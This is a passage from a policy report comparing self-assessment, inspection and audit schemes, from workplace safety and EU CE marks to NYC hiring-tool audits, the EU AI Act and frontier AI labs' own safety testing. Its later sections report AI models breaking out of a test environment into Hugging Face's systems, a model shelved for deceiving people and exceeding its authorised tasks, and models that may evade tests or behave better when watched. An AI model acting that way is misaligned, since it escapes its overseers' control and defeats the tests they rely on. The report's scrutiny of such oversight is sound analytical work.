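The evidence on government inspections is much better, because regulators have sometimes chosen which workplaces to inspect at random. California's workplace safety agency did so in some dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not.

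A study of workplace safety inspections counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' own logs, because inspections often lead companies to keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to increase. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected companies had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs than companies that were not inspected. The fall in costs makes it less likely that workers had just stopped claiming for minor injuries. The study found no effect on employment, sales or company survival.

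Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same researchers' study of a much larger federal programme, which targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent. Both studies measured injuries, which self-assessment is supposed to prevent, but neither tested whether employers became better at assessing their own hazards.

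Inspections may also determine whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and found that they were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because some had only wanted to placate the regulator.

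Factories with poor records were also less likely to keep their commitments, so the companies that most needed to improve benefited least. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. Their evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial because companies chose whether to commit, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

Customers can have a similar influence. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified companies in China complied with the standards to different degrees, depending partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. The companies held certificates from outside bodies, so certification alone evidently did not ensure compliance.

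### Making it safe to admit a mistake

Unlike surveillance, which makes faults harder to hide, aviation's reporting system makes them easier to admit. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

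The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report such near misses. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine her or suspend her licence, provided she has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

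A pilot who reports her own mistake gains some protection if the FAA hears about it from somebody else, whereas an English hospital board could lose rating points by admitting a breach. The reporting system has received more than two million reports and has alerted airlines and airports to many specific hazards. But nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented, and the number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

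Reports also have no effect if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 85 close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years. Pilots had been voluntarily reporting such encounters for more than a decade.

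### How often do products with a CE mark fail checks?

European product rules let companies declare their own compliance, but authorities can demand the evidence later. A company that wants to sell a toaster in the European Union tests it against the legal requirements and puts the results in a technical file. It then signs a declaration that the toaster complies and marks it "CE". For some riskier products, such as gas boilers, the company must also involve an outside body.

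The manufacturer must keep the file for ten years. National authorities can ask to see the file, buy and test a toaster, and order a recall. A customer injured by a defective toaster can claim compensation without proving the manufacturer was careless. These checks and liabilities come after the sale, so they work best against companies that authorities and courts can reach.

In 2017, the European Commission reported that authorities had found breaches in 32 percent of the toys they inspected, 40 percent of protective equipment, 47 percent of construction products and 58 percent of electronics. Authorities tend to inspect products they already suspect, so the rates for everything on sale are probably lower. Some of the breaches concerned missing consumer information rather than physical danger. A CE mark therefore does not guarantee compliance, but the figures do not show whether products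 would be worse without the scheme.

Foreign sellers on online marketplaces can be hard to sue or fine. Since 2021, the EU has required many products to have a responsible person or company in the EU. Yet in 2024 the trade association Toy Industries of Europe reported that 80 percent of the toys it bought from outside sellers on online marketplaces broke EU safety rules. The true rate may be lower, because the sample was small and the association represents established toymakers who compete with these sellers.

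### Which safeguards have the best evidence?

The ranking below reflects how confident we can be that each safeguard works, which is a separate question from how large its effect is.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent checks that an organisation cannot choose or predict | Randomised studies of American inspections and of pollution audits in Gujarat | Gujarat combined back-checks with random assignment and central payment of auditors |
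| 2 | Close surveillance of organisations that promise to police themselves | Ten years of data on American factories | Factories chose whether to make the promise |
| 3 | Peer inspection with grades and financial consequences | Improvement at nuclear plants after INPO began | No non-members to compare, and the NRC was also active |
| 4 | Confidential reporting of near misses | Specific hazards that pilots brought to light | No estimate of accidents prevented |
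| 5 | Self-declaration with liability, files and spot checks | Authorities find many bad products and can remove them | No comparison with a market without the scheme |
| 6 | Outside certification of management systems | Chinese companies complied more when customers monitored them | Certificates may cover procedures more than results |

The order of the third, fourth and fifth is debatable, since none of them has a proper comparison group. A voluntary code without penalties would come last, because in the best comparison, companies that adopted one improved more slowly than those that did not. The ranking leaves out the output floor for banks because it does not make their estimates more accurate.

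### The Pentagon's cybersecurity scores

Since 2017, American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet NIST cybersecurity standards. For most of that time, the Defense Department largely relied on them to assess themselves. They score themselves on 110 requirements, starting at 110 points and losing one, three or five for most of those they miss, so the lowest possible score is −203.

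A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Inside Defense reported that the military services and agencies had no process for checking whether contractors used these protections. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) found that the ten research contractors it examined also did not consistently apply the required controls. Four of the ten did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, according to MeriTalk.

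Ten contractors are too few to represent the industry, and meeting every requirement is hard. A company with a 98 percent chance of meeting each of 110 independent requirements would have about an 11 percent chance of meeting them all. But multifactor authentication is one of the most basic requirements, so not all the failures were technicalities.

Some scores were badly wrong. In 2021, the contractor MORSE Corp gave itself a score of 104. A consultant put the score at −142 the next year, but the company took almost another year to correct the record, and by then it had received a subpoena. It later paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that in such cases a company can be liable for a false declaration even if nobody has broken into its network. Employees can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money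 recovered, which gives those who know a score is false a reason to report it.

The department announced a stricter scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in 2019. In the first phase, which began in November 2025, contractors could still assess themselves. The second phase, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors with sensitive information to have an outside assessor read their records, interview staff and test some of their security measures. The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026.

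It gave the cost to small companies as its main reason. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that the department estimated a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, of which only $31,000 would go to the assessors. The US Small Business Administration estimated that total costs could reach $594,000, but this includes security measures that many contractors should have had since 2017. Assessors were also in short supply, with only 633 certified by late 2025.

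Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the pause, arguing that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that the scheme checked contractors at a single moment although threats constantly change. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports that she told a conference more than half of the 1,100 responses to a consultation supported the pause. Her criticism applies at least as much to the remaining self-assessments, which contractors at the higher level need to repeat only every three years, as long as they state each year that they still comply.

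Contractors seem unsure of their scores. *CMMC's paradox* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports on a survey for CyberSheath, a company that advises contractors on these rules, which found that the average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026 while confidence in the scores fell. Only two thirds of those who had submitted a score in 2026 were very or extremely confident that it was accurate (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Still, an average of 51 means that many contractors admit to serious gaps, so the scores are not simply an empty checklist.

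For now, contractors still assess themselves, and the DoD CIO promises that the government will assess selected companies. These checks could be a strong safeguard if the government chose some companies at random and tested their systems, but a contractor that was unlikely to be checked would have little reason to fear them. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the pause could increase contractors' legal exposure for false self-assessments.

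By late October, a task force had outlined possible reforms, including clearer rules on which information needs protection and a narrower second phase. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* notes that the department had not approved any of them. In December, a Florida assessment firm sued the department, arguing that the department had suspended the outside checks without going through the required public process, according to *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026).

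## Have the AI audits and assessments required by law already become empty?

Few laws that require assessments of AI have much of a record yet. They are newer than the scheme in which American defence contractors score their own cybersecurity, which has run long enough for some badly wrong scores to come to light. New York City has enforced a requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and Canada's federal departments have had rules for assessing their own automated decision systems since 2019. The European Union's AI Act covers far more products, but companies won't have to assess the riskiest ones until December 2027.

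### What a bias audit in New York measures

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so the women's "impact ratio" is 40 percent ÷ 50 percent, or 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the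 share of each group that scores above the median.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

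Even an accurate ratio can miss serious bias. If an employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers among 1,000 applicants, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, while nearly all of the top 50 are men. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

### Who decides whether the law applies?

Employers decide for themselves whether the law requires an audit. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same tool therefore needs an audit if its score counts for 60 percent of a decision and an interview for 40 percent, but not if those weights are reversed.

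In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about other parts of the job market.

An employer without a visible audit may have broken the law, but it may also use no automated tool, or one that the law doesn't cover. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Employers can send candidates the notice by email or post, so failing to find one doesn't prove a violation either. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. If only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, 18 audits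 would mean 90 percent compliance. If 300 did, compliance would be 6 percent.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

Some employers may have hidden bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. The fine for a single continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, but a published audit could give plaintiffs evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost much more. Disclosing bad results could therefore cost an employer more than withholding them, as it could for the American companies that admitted weak financial controls.

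### What the published audits contain

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits from the 2023 search were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 30 ratios and each had a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be about 50 percent.

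A low ratio does not prove that a tool is biased, especially when a group is small. Still, these audits often produced unfavorable results, so the scheme is not just a source of clean certificates.

Some of the audits, however, contained no useful information about the tool. The city lets auditors use "test data" when there is too little real data, and has set no standard for such data. About 16 percent of the audit reports used test data. In some cases, auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, however biased the real tool is, so an employer can publish such an audit without learning whether its tool is biased.

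In 83 percent of the audits, the real data also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which the city forbids auditors to infer. Suppose another 20 applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.

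Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case for each group, 70 percent of the ratios would be below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

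An audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers hire for different jobs and set different passing scores. Four companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appear to have posted results from the same analyses. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer they were considering.

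The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Auditors may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But an employer can choose and pay its own auditor, as factories did under the ordinary system in Gujarat. The rules also let auditors decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. In some audits, one firm declared that a tool had "passed" even though the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

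### Checking the city's checks

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

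This was effectively a back-check of the regulator, and the regulator did badly. It had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody had confirmed the problems, and one company could account for several, so the result doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. All 32 had published an audit, so the review didn't cover employers that published none.

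The agency relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline were misdirected. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

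In its defence, the agency said that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It would have had trouble finding any, because applicants often can't tell whether a tool has scored them or whether the law covers it, and those who do complain may not reach the agency. The agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better reviews of audits, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

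The extent of the agency's powers is unclear. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the agency no power to start its own investigations, while the Comptroller concluded that it could act without a complaint but rarely did.

Enforcement may now be getting tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes more money, more staff and a more aggressive approach at the agency under its commissioner, Sam Levine. But the agency also enforces many other consumer and labour laws, so hiring tools may not be a priority.

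### Is the audit at fault, or the law around it?

Defenders of bias audits can reasonably say that the Cornell search came too early. Enforcement had begun less than four months before, the definition of a covered tool was confusing, and there were few experienced auditors. On this view, employers published few audits because the law was unclear and nobody made them comply, so the low number doesn't show that the audits themselves are useless. Audits that start badly can also improve, as Gujarat's pollution audits did when they became much more accurate after the reform.

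Time alone does not seem to have solved the problem. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up reports in 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although employers need a new audit every year. Some employers may have stopped using the tools or decided that the law did not apply to them. The defence is also weaker for the quality of the audits. The city's rules allowed auditors to use poor test data, leave large gaps in the demographic data and pool different employers' results, so strict enforcement of those rules would not fix these weaknesses.

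Local Law 144 has a mixed record on the three signs of emptiness. Some of the audits are empty, but others give a partial but useful warning. The Comptroller's back-check suggests that many flaws in published audits went unnoticed. The audits based on random scores are like a surgical checklist that a nurse marks complete although the team skipped it, except that the auditors disclosed what they had done. Nobody knows whether hiring in New York has become fairer, because there is no reliable count of the tools in use and most of their results are not public.

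### Canada's questionnaire for government systems

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a self-assessment that doesn't require an outside auditor. Before a federal department starts using an automated system to make or support decisions about people, the official in charge of the programme must complete the assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires regular updates, including whenever the system's function or scope changes.

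The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The risk questions cover matters such as the type of decision, the data and the possible effects on people. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk gets a 15 percent deduction from its risk score.

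That deduction can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. A system with 55 percent of the possible risk points is at level III, where this requirement applies. The deduction would bring it down to about 47 percent and level II, where the system may decide without direct human involvement. Some of the points that count toward the deduction depend on whether the department has a documented process, for example for testing data for bias. English hospitals could meet many of their standards in the same way, by showing that a process existed.

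*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the departments that have used the questionnaire include those for employment, transport and veterans, as well as the national police. The government has repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring, which suggests that officials are still trying to improve the scheme but also makes old and new scores harder to compare. A consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed the directive's scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

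Judging coverage requires comparing the number of published assessments with the number of systems that needed one. A completed form doesn't show whether the answers are accurate, whether staff carry out the safeguards they report, or whether systems with higher scores do more harm. Without evidence on those points, it is too early to call the Canadian scheme sound or empty.

### What makers may assess themselves under the EU's AI Act

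The AI Act, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex in 2024, classes a system as "high-risk" if it has certain sensitive uses or is a safety component of certain products. Such systems must go through conformity assessment before sale, usually by the maker alone:

| High-risk system | Who does the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control, courts or critical infrastructure | The maker |
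| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The maker, if it fully applies official standards that cover the requirements; otherwise an outside body |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the existing law on that product requires, often an outside body |

A maker of hiring software therefore needs no outside auditor in the EU, whereas an employer that uses it in New York may need one. But the European assessment is much broader. The maker must prepare a technical file that describes the system's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits. The file must also explain how people will oversee the system, how the company manages risks, and how it will monitor the system after sale.

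The maker assesses itself by checking that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and that the technical file shows the AI system does too. It also confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. It then declares compliance and attaches the CE mark, as makers of household appliances do. Much of this work is comparing documents, so its value will depend on whether the tests they describe were good enough to reveal a fault.

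A maker can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's list. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must perform a limited task, such as a narrow procedural one, preparing for a human decision, or polishing work a person has finished. Software that only puts CVs into a standard format might qualify. A tool that profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they will perform at work, never qualifies.

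The maker must write down its reasons before selling the system and give them to the authorities on request. The 2024 text also required it to register the system in an EU database. These records are an advantage over New York's law, which lets an employer decide that it is exempt without telling anyone. European authorities can reclassify a system and fine a maker that mislabeled it to avoid the rules, but they can do this only if they examine some of the systems that makers have called low-risk.

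### How the EU postponed the test

The high-risk rules were due to begin applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay affecting uses of AI such as analysing CVs, marking exams and judging loan applications, as Euronews (2025) reported. The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed in July 2026 and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

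One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This is reasonable, because a company can't reliably judge its own compliance if nobody has explained what a requirement means in practice.

The amendment changed duties as well as dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes simpler documentation requirements for small and medium-sized companies and some larger ones, and a ban on AI that generates sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and gave companies more legal freedom to process personal data to detect bias. That last change could help with a problem seen in New York,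 where auditors often didn't know applicants' race or sex.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo objects that the Act still demands too much of companies with high-risk systems, whereas someone worried about empty checklists might object to how much of the assessment the makers do themselves. Because of the amendment, evidence on either objection will take longer to arrive.

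Parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But no maker has yet had to complete the assessment for high-risk systems, so there are no required declarations to verify and no outcomes to compare. It is too early to say whether the scheme works, though the high failure rates among other CE-marked products are a reason for caution.

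The delay may also permanently reduce the number of systems that makers have to assess. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline, but companies that sell stand-alone systems to private customers have 16 more months to release products that may never need an assessment.

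## How far do the leading AI companies still grade their own safety?

EU rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models already apply, and so does a California law, but both leave most of the assessment to the companies that develop these models. Each company writes its own safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. It designs and runs most of the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. It then publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it has.

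In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. In July, models in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got past its controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders have since gained a larger role in assessing safety, but the companies mostly choose which outsiders to admit and what to show them.

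### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

In early August 2026, OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI may not release a model at the level below, "High", until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until it could meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the evidence behind the pause as preliminary.

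Company staff, or people they report to, take every decision on the way to release:

| Step | Who does it at OpenAI | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks and set the thresholds | Staff | OpenAI may consult experts and governments |
| Design and run the tests | Staff | Other organisations also test the most capable models |
| Interpret the results | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders | OpenAI may ask for expert opinions |
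| Decide | Senior leaders, who can reject the group's advice | No formal role |
| Oversee the decision | A committee of the board | No formal role |

OpenAI described its current reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before the public can use it. Once staff have the model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. OpenAI publishes the system card only when it releases the model, so the public learns the test results after the model has already had this access.

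Governments sometimes intervene informally. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements. The framework explains how OpenAI interprets its tests. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new level of risk, but staff also consider expert opinion, attempts to misuse the model and the reliability of the tests before reaching what the company calls "a holistic judgment".

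Some judgement is unavoidable, because a model may do better with different tools or instructions than it did in the test. OpenAI therefore treats a single test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. But this reliance on judgement means outsiders cannot tell from the framework which results would stop a release.

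Some thresholds are also much vaguer than others. For cyberattacks, the top tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. For manipulation of the public, OpenAI gives no tiers and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. For loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, OpenAI calls most of its tiers "exploratory".

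The second tier describes a model that can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of test, so a clean result on an ordinary test can't rule one out. Researchers can tell a model to hide something and see whether the monitors notice, but that measures how well it hides things on request, not whether it would do so on its own.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must disclose in the model report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

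In the EU, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code sends its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. The code is stricter about outside testing than the state laws are. Under it, independent evaluators should take part unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

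OpenAI wrote its second framework to satisfy both the California law and the EU code. The company commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and to publishing and justifying any important change within 30 days. It is less definite about consulting outsiders, writing only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

These laws give legal weight to documents that companies first wrote voluntarily. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the commitments in these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. Grading the text can expose vague promises, but it can't show whether companies do what they promised. A company that must follow its own framework also has a reason to promise little, much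 as some Canadian hospitals complied with surgical checklists they had rewritten to suit themselves.

The penalties in California and the EU differ enormously. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. If an honest report would delay a model by a month and cost the company $50 million, the fine would have to be 50 times larger to cancel out the gain from a false report, even if the state were certain to detect it. The EU can fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A 1 in 12 chance of that fine would cancel out the same $50 million gain. Whistleblowers, lawsuits and bad publicity make lying riskier in both places.

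### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the two-page document asks for four layers of control:

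1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "aim" to hold the board review by then, according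 to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it carries no penalties for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies have also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. None of the dated commitments covers who may be an auditor, what the auditor may see or whether the public will learn the result. In Gujarat, pollution audits became much more accurate when factories could no longer choose and pay their own auditors and somebody repeated some of the measurements, but a deadline for hiring an auditor requires neither change.

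Voluntary schemes can become stronger, as INPO did when nuclear executives gave it more authority. The AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and their accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law. But so far it gives nobody the kind of power that INPO has over a reluctant company.

### Tests that stopped a model

At least one of OpenAI's self-assessments has stopped a release. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

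The model would probably have passed if the tests had been an empty checklist. Still, OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and the public cannot see how many other models barely passed. Another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, but its release alone does not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problems or become more willing to accept them.

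The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs its own tests of AI models, concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute let both models attack its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both broke in during every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access.

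This resembles a back-check, but it confirmed a danger that the developer had already admitted. Inspectors caught failures at English hospitals by checking standards that the hospitals claimed to meet. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model that its developer had rated as low-risk.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases for its training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Nimrod's safety case listed the fatal hazard without resolving it, so it matters a great deal whether OpenAI stops training when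 its own documents leave a serious hazard unresolved. According to the Japanese summary, the company may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short.

### Late reports and shorter reviews

Companies have missed some of their own deadlines. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. In May 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. Today, a company that released a new frontier model without a safety report would risk breaking a California law that did not apply then.

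The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had also cut its review times significantly since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who handled preparedness at the company, responded that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He may have been right, because software can run tests in hours that would take people weeks. But software does not give staff more time to investigate unexpected results, and outsiders could not see how much of the time saved came from shortening those investigations.

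These episodes are weak evidence about late 2026, since they are more than a year old and nobody compared their number with the number of promises that companies kept. The July break-in is more recent and more serious. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, and the company's second framework covers models used only internally in just some cases.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

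Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks outsiders usually see a model too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have prevented the July break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Such a test also shows little about how well the company monitors its own use of the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but the break-in supports its argument about timing.

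After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
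| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

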